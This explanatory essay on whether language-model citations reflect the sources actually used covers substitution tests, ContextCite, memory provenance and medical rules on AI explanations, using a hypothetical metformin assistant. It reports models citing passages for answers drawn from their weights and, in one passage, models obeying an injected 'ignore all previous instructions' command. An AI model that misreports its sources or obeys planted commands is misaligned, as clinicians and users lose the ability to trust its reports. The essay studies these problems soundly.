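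The check did not eliminate the effect for relevant but uncited documents. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead. This happened for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. They also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search for information, using rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more.

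In Khan and Bhuyan's experiment on the Wikipedia questions, a few words could pull a citation away from a good source. They conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful, but the experiment doesn't quite show that, because the model may still have taken Ledger's name from the article about him, and its original citation may have been faithful. The experiment does show that the model sometimes chooses citations by matching words, so a citation on its own is weak evidence that the model used the source.

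### When the record contradicts the weights

A more direct test is to change the fact in the source. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared both in a model's answer and in the retrieved passages. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages, but if it repeated the original, the number must have come from the weights because it was no longer in the input.

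They tried this on five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one version of Llama 3.1. The models mostly followed the altered passages. The share of answers that came from the weights was 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model (0.5 billion weights), 13.3% for the largest (14 billion) and 15.7% for Llama, which has 8 billion. It also depended on how far the false year was from the true one:

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B, answers from the weights | Qwen2.5-14B, answers from the weights |
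|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The models therefore seem to follow a source less often when it is less plausible. This is often sensible, but it could cause problems when guidance changes greatly, because the new rule would look implausible to a model trained on the old one.

In about a quarter of all cases, the largest Qwen model's answer included both the number from the passage and the number it had learned in training, with a warning that the source seemed wrong. A clinician would probably want to see such a disagreement, but the other models almost never showed it.

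The four models with at least 3 billion weights gave citations for 89% to 100% of the answers they drew from their weights, about the same rate as for answers they drew from the passages. The citations for answers from the weights couldn't be correct, because Abbas and colleagues had removed the number from every passage.

Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but when given the altered passages, it followed them in 191 of those cases. So even if the hospital's model can state the metformin rule with both stores switched off, it may still use the guideline when it has one.

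An earlier version of the test roughly doubled the measured rates because it left the original number in the passages' titles, where the models could read it. The corrected version still tests only passages that contradict what the model learned in training. A model may reject those passages but use one that agrees with its training, so the experiment can't show how much an unaltered passage contributed.

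Contradictions between stored records can do more damage. In *An Interpretable Memory Decision Controller for LLM Agents Based on Three-Signal Complementarity*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stored both correct answers and common misconceptions, then tested models on questions that invite false answers. The models gave false answers 53.0% of the time with these records in the input, compared with 23.0% without any records. The proposed remedy scores the records for relevance, agreement and risk before they reach the model, and can leave them out. This lowered the rate to 23.3%, about the same as with no records, so it prevented the harm but the correct records brought no benefit on this measure.

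### Can another program check the citation?

Developers often check citations with a language-inference model, which estimates whether a passage implies a statement. Abbas and colleagues tested whether such a check could pick out the answers that came from the weights. The check did no better than chance on any of the six models.

They explain that a model answering from memory chooses a passage that agrees with its answer, so a check for agreement is bound to miss the problem. That is right for ordinary use. If the label does state a threshold of 30, no check of its text can show whether the model needed it. But their explanation can't account for their result, because in their experiment the passages contradicted the answers from the weights. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the answer's number for none of the 35 answers from the weights and for 96.5% of the cited answers from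 the passages. Searching for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the checker must have missed plainly wrong numbers. This is a different weakness, and a worrying one for drug thresholds.

### Removing records from the input

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, measure use by ablation, without relying on the model's citations. They call this contributive attribution, because it looks for sources that cause a statement, and contrast it with corroborative attribution, which looks for sources that support one. A misread passage would count under the first and not under the second. ContextCite is close to LIME, with whole sentences as the features:

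1. Take the answer that the model has already given, and split the retrieved text into *d* sentences.
2. Remove a random half or so of the sentences and calculate how probable the same answer now is. Repeat this, for example 32 times.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the probability from the sentences that were present:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*_d*v*_d

Here *vᵢ* is 1 if sentence *i* was present and 0 if not, and the weight *wᵢ* is the sentence's score. The fitting procedure (LASSO) pushes most scores to zero, on the assumption that only a few sentences matter. 32 runs were therefore enough in an example with 98 sentences, whereas removing each sentence separately would take 98.

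On three datasets, removing the sentences that ContextCite scored highest usually reduced the probability of the answer at least as much as removing those chosen by other methods, including the model's attention and embedding similarity. When someone had hidden a command such as "ignore all previous instructions" in the retrieved text and the model obeyed it, ContextCite gave that command the highest score more than 95% of the time.

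If an answer comes entirely from the weights, removing sentences should barely change it, and all the scores should be near zero. But scores can also be low for a record that the model did use.

### Two notes with the same lab result

Suppose the input contains two notes about the metformin patient, one from the kidney clinic and one from the family doctor, and both give the eGFR as 28. The engineers remove them in every combination:

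| Notes in the input | Probability of advising "stop" |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 |
| Kidney clinic only | 0.9 |
| Family doctor only | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.2 |

Removing one note at a time gives each note a score of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. An engineer who ran only this test would report that neither note affected the advice, although the assistant probably would not have given it with both notes removed.

Shapley values avoid this by averaging over the orders in which one could add the notes. If the kidney clinic's note comes first, it raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. If it comes second, it adds nothing. The average is

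½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0 = 0.35

and the family doctor's note gets 0.35 too. Together they account for 0.7 of the 0.9. The remaining 0.2 is the probability without either note, and it comes from the rest of the prompt and the weights. This calculation can't divide it any further.

ContextCite's formula would also give the notes equal scores here, if one tried all four combinations equally often and left out the push towards zero. But a linear formula cannot express that the second note adds nothing once the first is present. It would predict a probability of 0.96 with both notes and 0.38 with neither.

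Even the Shapley values don't show which note the model used. A model that always takes the eGFR from the kidney clinic's note, and uses the family doctor's note only when the clinic's is missing, would produce the same table, and each note would still get 0.35. The equal split is a fair way to share credit, but it doesn't measure what happened in the original run.

The number of runs needed to compute exact Shapley values doubles with each record, so five records need 32 runs and twenty need over a million. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is feasible only for a few documents, and that a common shortcut assumes the documents are independent. Documents that a search returns for the same question usually overlap, so this assumption tends to fail for them.

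*MaxShapley* (2025) describes a method for sharing credit among sources with overlapping content. It splits the answer into key points, has a language model score how well each source supports each point, and computes Shapley values from those scores. This takes less computation than rerunning the model on every combination of sources. However, the scores still measure support rather than reliance, so a label that the model never needed could get full credit for the threshold.

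### Comparing the answer with and without the records

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether such methods can distinguish answers that came from the weights from answers that came from the passages. They scored each method by how often it correctly ranked a random pair containing one answer of each kind, so 0.5 is chance. ContextCite scored 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B, but only 35 answers came from the weights, so the true figure could be up to about 0.1 higher or lower. Their explanation is that removing a passage lowers the support for every possible answer, so it doesn't show which source led the model to choose one answer over the others.

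The best methods compared the model's probabilities at the disputed number with and without all the passages, and their scores averaged 0.79 across the six models. That is still too low for warning users, because at least 55% of the warnings would have been false at any setting. The comparison also mainly detects whether the model could have answered without the passages. For claims where Qwen2.5-7B could do so, which would include a well-known drug rule, the score fell to 0.65.

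The hospital can run the substitution test itself, since the test requires access only to the guideline store. Staff could change the label's threshold from 30 to 20 in a test copy of the store and ask about invented patients with an eGFR of 28. If the assistant now permits metformin, it is following the retrieved label. If it still advises stopping the drug and cites the label, the advice probably comes from the weights, though it could also reflect caution about a source that looks wrong.

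### Which memories did an agent need?

An assistant that works for months builds up its own store of observations, tool results, summaries and past decisions. A log can list everything in the input when the assistant made a decision, but the list may be long and mostly irrelevant.

Subrahmanyam and Choudhary (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Influence*, look for a small set of records that is enough to preserve the decision. They prove that whenever any one of several records is enough by itself, as with the two notes, removing them one at a time gives each a score of zero. Adding records one at a time can also fail. If the drug list is in one record and the eGFR in another, neither is useful without the other, so each would appear not to matter when added alone.

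The JointCore method removes records in blocks. If the decision stays the same without a block, the method discards that block. If the decision changes, it puts the block back, splits it in half and tries each half. On 6,912 artificial tasks where the sufficient sets were known, JointCore always found the minimum sufficient set. It needed about 11 tests on average, compared with 30 for removing records one by one and leaving each out permanently if the decision didn't change.

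In the metformin case, JointCore would discard one of the two notes and keep the other. The order of the search would determine which one it kept. The result would therefore show that the kept note was enough, given the other records that remained, but not that the decision needed that note.

The results were more troubling when Subrahmanyam and Choudhary tested real language models, running 432 tasks on each of four models with 12 to 70 billion weights. The selected records always preserved the model's decision, but they contained the evidence the task logically required in only 59% to 85% of cases. The models often reached the same decision without adequate grounds. A set of records that reproduces the advice to stop metformin might therefore leave out the eGFR. The results also depended on whether the researchers deleted the omitted records or replaced them with the word "unknown". All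 the tasks were artificial workflows, so nobody knows how often such patterns occur in real histories.

### Memories that the assistant wrote itself

A stored memory may itself come partly from the weights. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) points out that a model told only to paraphrase a report can still correct it or add to it using what it learned in training. Suppose a kidney specialist's note gives only an eGFR of 28, and the assistant files it as "eGFR 28, metformin contraindicated". The next month, the assistant cites this summary when it advises stopping the drug. The summary supports the advice, and the model may have used it, but the assistant added the contraindication, which was not in the specialist's note.

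*The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the term "attribution laundering" for treating agreement with generated text as support from the original source. In one test, a program condensed retrieved passages to about 8% of their length before the model answered. The citations scored 0.86 for precision, roughly the share that supported their claims, when checked against the summaries, but 0.12 when checked against passages from the original sources. The low figure partly depends on the automatic procedure that matched summaries to their sources, so it isn't a direct count of unsupported claims. Still, a hospital that condenses its notes should keep a link from every sentence of the summary to the original.

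Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, built such links for a different kind of memory, the lessons that an agent draws from earlier tasks. They first studied tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts without memory but failed with it. A language model judged that 52% of these 355 failures followed from a stored lesson, most often because the lesson was wrong. In a simulated household, for instance, one stored rule was that a lamp task was finished once the object stood beside the lit lamp, although the record of the earlier run contradicted this.

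The WikiTrace system stores each lesson with links to the full record of the run it came from and to an analysis of that run. The agent has instructions to open these links when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run. Across eight sets of tasks, WikiTrace averaged 90.2, compared with 87.0 for the same lessons without links and 79.5 without memory.

The links also seemed to reduce harm. With WikiTrace, the agent failed 4.5% of the tasks that it normally solved without memory, compared with 6.5% for the lessons alone. But when the researchers reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of them. Much of what looks like damage from memory could therefore be chance, and an investigator who looked only at the log of the failed run could not tell. The version without links also lacked the instruction to check, so some of the improvement may come from telling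 the agent to be sceptical.

The link mainly shows an auditor where the assistant learned something. If the assistant had learned "stop metformin below 45" from a single patient's case, anyone could follow the link and see that. The log would also show whether the assistant opened the original record, though opening a file doesn't prove that its contents affected the answer.

### Keeping facts out of the weights

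If a model's weights held no facts, any fact in its answer would have to come from a record. Several groups have tried to train models whose weights hold fewer facts.

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, move facts into a database during training. Where the training text states a fact, the model has to write a lookup, and the database returns the value. The training loss leaves out the returned value, so the model gets no reward for predicting it:

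loss = −Σ ln *p*(token *t*), over all tokens *t* except the values from the database

The model therefore learns to look up the value instead of memorizing it, and a person can read or correct the entry. A follow-up, *Co-LMLM* (2026), replaces written lookups with vectors. It reports more precise facts than the earlier design, and the returned values remain readable. But the query is now a list of numbers, so it is again hard to explain why the model retrieved one entry and not another. In both designs, the weights still determine when the model looks something up and how it uses the result. For example, a database could hold the threshold of 30 for metformin, but the comparison with 28 would still take place in the weights.

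Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, instead replace the names of people, places and other entities in the training text with labels such as "PERSON184", so that the model can learn how sentences work without learning facts about those entities. When someone uses the model, a program replaces the names in the question and the documents in the same way and restores them in the answer.

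Researchers trained pairs of small models, with up to 3 billion weights, that differed only in whether their training text contained names. Without documents in the input, the largest model trained with names correctly answered 40.3% of the questions in one test of facts, while its "knowledgeless" twin answered 3.8%. When the input contained the relevant text, the twin did slightly better, with 49.8% against 46.8%.

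They also tested a pair of models with 1.7 billion weights on passages from a Wikipedia search:

| Questions | Ordinary model: score | Knowledgeless model: score | Ordinary model: declined to answer | Knowledgeless model: declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 35.7 | 44.9 | 11% | 19% |
| TriviaQA | 52.8 | 63.4 | 10% | 17% |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 79.6 | 84.2 | 13% | 20% |

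The knowledgeless model scores higher but also refuses more often. If the scores count only answered questions, it got about 36% of all questions right on Natural Questions and the ordinary model 32%, so about half of its advantage would disappear. In a separate test where the models could decide when to search, the knowledgeless model gave fewer unsupported answers (13.2% against 21.5% on the same questions).

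The weights also still hold some facts. The program that finds names missed an estimated 10% to 13% of them, and a description can identify someone without a name. More importantly for medicine, Cohen and colleagues kept numbers and dates, because removing them would make the text hard to follow. They targeted names of particular things, such as people, places and products, and a generic drug name like "metformin" may well not count as one. A sentence about metformin and an eGFR below 30 could then remain unchanged in the training text, since the method was built to keep general knowledge about substances. The method would probably do more to stop the model from recalling facts about a named patient.

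These models are also far smaller than those a hospital would use, and Cohen and colleagues trained each one further for every test. It is still unknown whether a large medical model could lose its memorized facts but keep its ability to reason about disease.

### Refusing to make claims without evidence

A developer can also restrict what the system outputs without changing its weights. *Position: The Data Provenance–Parametric Divide in Large Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that a system should make a factual claim only if it can identify evidence that entails it, and should otherwise abstain. One component would write the text and another would authorize each claim. The paper also proposes a measure, the Parametric Leakage Ratio, of how many factual claims the system outputs without such evidence. The paper names healthcare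 as a field where this matters.

This rule would stop the assistant from stating a drug threshold that no document in its store contains, which would help a clinician who wants to check the advice. But it requires only that a document support the claim, not that the model used that document. The model could still take the metformin threshold from its weights, and the authorizing component would approve it because the label entails the claim. The component would also need to be much better at handling numbers than the checker that Abbas and colleagues tested.

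How many useful statements the component blocks depends on how strictly it applies the rule. The advice that this patient should stop metformin combines the eGFR threshold in the label with the eGFR in her note, so a component that accepted only claims found in a single document would block it. To allow the advice, the component would have to accept evidence from several documents and check the reasoning that connects them. Statements about what is missing are even harder to check. "There is no other reason in the record to change her treatment" is useful to a clinician, but no passage states it, and the component could confirm it only by searching the whole record.

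## What does medicine ask of an explanation, and do explanations help clinicians?

A clinician can check the metformin advice against a document that supports it, even if the model never used that document. The rules on medical software mostly concern this kind of checking and general facts about the software, such as how its developers trained it and how well it performs. They contain very little about what caused a particular answer.

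### A basis that the clinician can review

In the US, whether a clinician can check the assistant's advice helps determine whether the assistant is a medical device, which FDA regulates. In 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. To qualify, the software has to meet four criteria:

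1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and similar equipment.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not have to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

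Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reproduces the full wording of the fourth criterion, which covers what the software is intended to do. The criterion doesn't require developers to show that clinicians actually carry out the review.

FDA revised its interpretation of the criteria in January 2026 with final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaces a 2022 version. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that FDA issued the guidance without asking for public comment. They also note that it never specifically mentions AI, although the head of the agency announced it as a way to promote AI innovation.

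The law firm Frier Levitt reports that, for the fourth criterion, FDA recommends stating the software's intended use, intended patients, required inputs and, in plain language, how its developers built and validated the algorithm. According to National Law Review, FDA also considers how urgent the decision is and how much of it the software automates. Clinicians have less time to review a recommendation when the decision is urgent.

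The assistant might well meet the fourth criterion for the metformin patient. It could show the eGFR of 28 from her record next to the passage from the current label, and the clinician could compare the two in under a minute. The clinician would then have reviewed a basis for the advice, if "basis" means a justification. She still wouldn't know whether the model took the threshold from the label or from its weights, but the criterion doesn't clearly require her to. If "basis" meant the cause of the output, probably no large language model could meet the criterion at present.

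The criterion is harder to apply when no document contains the answer. Suppose the assistant advised stopping a drug because the patient's history resembled that of other patients who did badly. The clinician could learn something about the software from a list of inputs and a description of a validation study, but she couldn't use them to review the reasoning for this patient.

### The US rule on source attributes

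Another US rule covered predictive tools in electronic health record software, such as sepsis alerts. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the federal certification program for this software. *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (Legal 500, 2026) cites survey data in which 99% of hospitals reported having a certified system in 2024.

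Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to give users facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supply. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* lists 31 attributes for predictive tools and 13 for evidence-based tools, such as an alert that applies a published guideline. Those for predictive tools include the intended use, known uses to avoid and how the tool was externally validated. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists descriptions of the training and test data. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) required developers to describe how they monitor the tool's validity and fairness over time, how valid and fair it is on local data and how often they update it.

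For the metformin assistant, this information would have described the origin of whole datasets only, not of individual drug labels. A simple alert based on the label would have been easier to check, because its attributes included a bibliographic citation and a revision date. None of the attributes covered what affected a single recommendation. The duty also applied only to tools that the software's developer supplied, so it would not have covered an assistant that the hospital built itself.

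ONC has now withdrawn the requirement in its HTI-5 final rule, which it published on October 28, 2026. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, from December 28 developers no longer have to provide source attributes for either kind of tool or follow the program's risk-management requirements for predictive ones. In *HTI-5 Final Rule*, its page about the rule, ONC presents the changes as a way to cut developers' compliance costs.

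ONC argued that clinicians rarely looked at the attributes. Its evidence, as National Law Review describes it, came from developers, who also bore the cost of providing the attributes. The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary posted on a medical blog, reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the requirement. It also reports that some commenters pointed out that the attributes' real readers were the hospital teams that buy software and oversee its safety.

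This is a good objection. A clinician with a patient in front of her has little use for a monitoring schedule, but a committee deciding whether to buy the assistant can use one. The hospital can still ask for the same facts in its contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, while a small rural hospital may have to accept what the developer offers.

### The EU's duties for medical devices

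The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats AI as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. Software that informs decisions about treatment usually needs such an assessment, so the metformin assistant would probably be high-risk if its developer sold it for this purpose.

Article 13 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that the hospital can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, the data used to train and test it. If the system can produce information that helps explain an output, the instructions must describe this ability, but the article doesn't prescribe a method of explanation. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can understand its limits, override it and stay aware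 of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically. The log could include the guideline passages in the input, but it wouldn't show whether the model used them.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. An amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the start date moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. EU device law already requires clinical evidence that a device works.

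| | Content | Origin | Use in this answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device exemption, fourth criterion | The clinician must be able to review a basis for the advice | FDA recommends describing how developers built and validated the software | No clear requirement | In force, with new FDA guidance since January 2026 |
| US source attributes | Inputs, plus a citation for evidence-based tools | Descriptions of datasets | No requirement | End on December 28, 2026 |
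| EU AI Act | Information that makes the output interpretable | Descriptions of datasets, where appropriate | Event logs, but no proof of cause | From August 2, 2028 for medical devices |

### Heat maps and radiologists' markings

Explanations are only worth requiring if clinicians make better decisions with them. Much of the research on this has used saliency maps of X-rays.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Radiologists outlined ten kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays, and a separate group of radiologists marked the same images to provide a human benchmark. One of the measures was the overlap between two marked areas *A* and *B*:

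overlap = (area in both *A* and *B*) / (area in *A* or *B* or both)

If a radiologist outlines 10 square centimetres and a map highlights 20, including all of the radiologist's 10, the overlap is 10/20, or 0.5. GradCAM generally located abnormalities better than the other six methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the human benchmark. The gap was larger for abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes.

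If the map overlaps poorly with the radiologists' outlines, the map may misrepresent what the network used, or it may be accurate and the network used something other than the abnormality. The outlines show only where the disease is, so they can't distinguish between these possibilities. In both cases, a doctor who used the map to locate the disease would be looking in the wrong place.

### Showing clinicians a biased model

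An explanation could still be useful if it helped clinicians notice that a model was wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomized study with 457 US hospital clinicians.

The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For some patients they also saw predictions from an AI model, either a standard one or one that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned each clinician to see the predictions alone or with heat maps. A biased model's heat map could highlight something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as bone, which an attentive clinician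 might have taken as a warning.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 percentage points. Adding heat maps recovered only about 2 of those points, and that difference could be chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a useful benefit is still possible. But even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without any AI.

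The study used written cases in an online survey, and its biases were cruder than those a hospital would be likely to meet. Crude biases are presumably easier to notice, which makes the result more worrying. The result also applies only to heat maps. A sentence such as "pneumonia is likely because the patient is 82" would probably have exposed the bias much better, if the system could produce it faithfully.

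### Do explanations make people more accurate or more agreeable?

Later trials suggest that clinicians often follow advice more when it comes with an explanation, whether or not the advice is right. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) had 220 physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice. Some saw the relevant area marked on the image, while others saw a general explanation that compared the image with typical examples. Marking the area made physicians more accurate when the advice was correct (about 93%, versus 85% with the general explanation) but not when it was wrong (about 24% versus 26%).

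Hur, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured acceptance directly in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour*. They asked 63 surgeons and physicians to make decisions about blood transfusion before and after seeing an AI system's advice, and calculated

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight measures how far a doctor moves from a first estimate towards the system's advice. If the doctor first estimates 40, the system advises 80 and the doctor moves to 60, the weight is 20/40, or 0.5. The average weight was 0.50 for advice alone, 0.61 for advice with a SHAP chart, and 0.73 for advice with both the chart and an explanation in clinical terms. Moving towards bad advice would raise the weight as much as moving towards good advice, so the trial shows that the explanations persuaded doctors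 to follow the advice more closely, but not that they improved care.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, measured how accurately ten sonographers estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's predictions, then with explanations as well. The explanations compared the scan with example images that the model had learned to use in making its predictions. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the predictions and to 14.3 when explanations were added. The last improvement was not statistically significant, and some sonographers did worse with explanations than without. The trial was too small to show much about who benefits, but it suggests that an average can hide opposite effects on different clinicians.

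### Trials with language models

Language models explain themselves in fluent prose, which may be more persuasive than a chart. The models can help doctors. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 physicians to work through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. Those with access scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took longer over each case. Because the trial only compared access with no access, it can't show whether GPT-4's explanations caused the gain.

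In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the model is wrong. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases with diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who got only correct recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

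All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output, and they were free to ignore the recommendations. Some of the gap may come from losing good advice on three cases. The trial had no group that worked without the model, so it doesn't show how much of the harm came from physicians following bad advice. But it shows that trained physicians who could read the whole recommendation still missed too many errors to do as well as the other group.

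The metformin clinician is in a better position than these physicians because she can check a short rule on the label and compare a single number with it. Physicians making a diagnosis usually have no equivalent rule to consult.

### How often do the sources support the answer?

Checking the label only works if it contains the claim. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how often this is true of medical answers in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*. Their program, SourceCheckup, works in four steps:

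1. It puts a medical question to a language model and asks for an answer with sources.
2. Another language model splits the answer into separate statements.
3. The program downloads the sources.
4. A language model judges whether any of the sources supports each statement.

The program was used to check seven models' answers to 800 questions, yielding about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by their own sources, and some sources contradicted the answer. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Doctors' independent assessments of samples mostly matched the program's.

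The two figures for GPT-4o also suggest that unsupported statements cluster. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of being supported, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). About half of the answers were actually fully supported. Some answers must therefore have several unsupported statements while many have none, so a clinician who finds one bad citation has reason to check the rest of that answer.

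An unsupported statement can still be true. SourceCheckup measures whether a cited source supports a statement, not whether the model used that source to produce it. FDA's fourth criterion also seems to require support. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones may cite better. The hospital can run the same kind of audit on its own assistant, which would be more useful than a published average because the assistant's document store contains different documents.

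### Can a model remember a patient?

A hospital might also train a model on its patients' records. The concern then is whether a stranger, rather than the clinician, can find out what information the model contains.

Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2025) developed tests for this in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*. They used a publicly available model trained on health records with names and other identifiers removed. The records were sequences of codes for diagnoses, drugs and test results. Some tests gave the model part of a patient's record and checked whether it produced the rest. Others examined whether the model's embeddings revealed information about patients in the training data.

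A model can correctly predict part of a patient's record without having memorized it. If the record contains type 2 diabetes and the model predicts metformin, it is probably right because so many patients with diabetes take metformin. Memorization is a more likely explanation when the model correctly predicts a rare infection that hardly anyone with the same history has. The tests are meant to separate these cases, because only the second exposes the individual.

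The risk grew with how much the tester already knew about the patient. Someone who knows only a patient's age and sex would learn little, and someone who already has a long list of the patient's test results may not need the model. The danger comes mostly from people who know an amount between these two, and it is greater for patients with unusual conditions. Results from one model trained on coded records can't establish how much a language model trained on doctors' notes would remember. Notes contain more free text for a model to repeat, so a hospital would have to test such a model separately.

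This kind of memory also complicates explanation. If a tool showed the clinician which past patients had influenced the metformin advice, she would learn where the advice came from, but the tool would also disclose those patients' records.

### Is it enough to know that the system works?

Some researchers think medicine should stop asking for explanations of individual outputs. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in health care*, argue that current methods can't justify a decision about a single patient. A heat map may highlight the right part of a lung without showing which features there affected the model's output, and the doctor will tend to assume the model used the ones she would have looked for. They recommend thorough validation on varied groups of patients instead, and see explanations mainly as a tool for developers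 and auditors.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) argues that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, evidence that a treatment works matters more than a theory of why, and that the same should hold for software. Doctors prescribed aspirin, for example, for decades before anyone understood how it worked. Metformin would also suit his argument, since doctors have used it for more than sixty years and researchers still debate exactly how it lowers blood sugar.

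Validation could certainly find a wrong metformin rule, but only if the hospital looks at the right patients. Suppose it tests the assistant on 1,000 people who take the drug:

| eGFR | Patients | Current label requires stopping | A model with the old rule advises stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or above | 850 | No | No |
| 30 to 59 | 120 | No | Yes |
| Below 30 | 30 | Yes | Yes |

A model that had learned the old rule would be wrong about all 120 patients in the middle group. It would still be right for 880 of the 1,000, or 88%, and would catch every patient who has to stop, so both numbers might look acceptable in a report. Someone has to suspect that the threshold matters before they think to split the results by group. An explanation that mentioned a limit of 60 could raise that suspicion, even if nobody could prove that the explanation was faithful.

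The comparison with drugs is also imperfect. A trial of metformin tablets remains informative about next year's tablets because they contain the same substance, but the assistant changes whenever its developer updates the model or the hospital edits the guideline store. If the FDA changed the threshold, last year's validation would not show whether the assistant follows the new label, and the hospital would have to test it again.

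Anyone who prefers validation to explanation should also regret the end of the source attributes, which included how a developer had validated its tool, how well the tool performed and whether it worked on local data. Ghassemi and colleagues want hospitals to rely on these facts.

Hospitals can collect some of this evidence themselves. Nonalgorithmic cites WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI software helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the figure to 84%, so reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the software had not. That share isn't necessarily the software's error rate, because the software may have referred doubtful requests to a person rather than rejected them. Measuring it did not require access to the model's weights.

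A hospital could likewise record how often clinicians reject the assistant's advice. But this record would miss the cases that Qazi and colleagues worry about, in which clinicians accept wrong advice. To find those, someone would also have to review a sample of accepted advice.

### A rule that anyone can read

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*, Rudin (2019) argues that developers should build models people can understand directly, rather than choose between unexplained models and doubtful explanations. If an explanation matched a model perfectly, she argues, the explanation could replace the model. An explanation that matches only 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and users don't know which cases those are. She disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for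 structured data with meaningful variables, such as lab values.

Her argument is very strong in the metformin case, because the rule fits on one line:

```
if the patient takes metformin and eGFR < 30:
    advise stopping metformin
```

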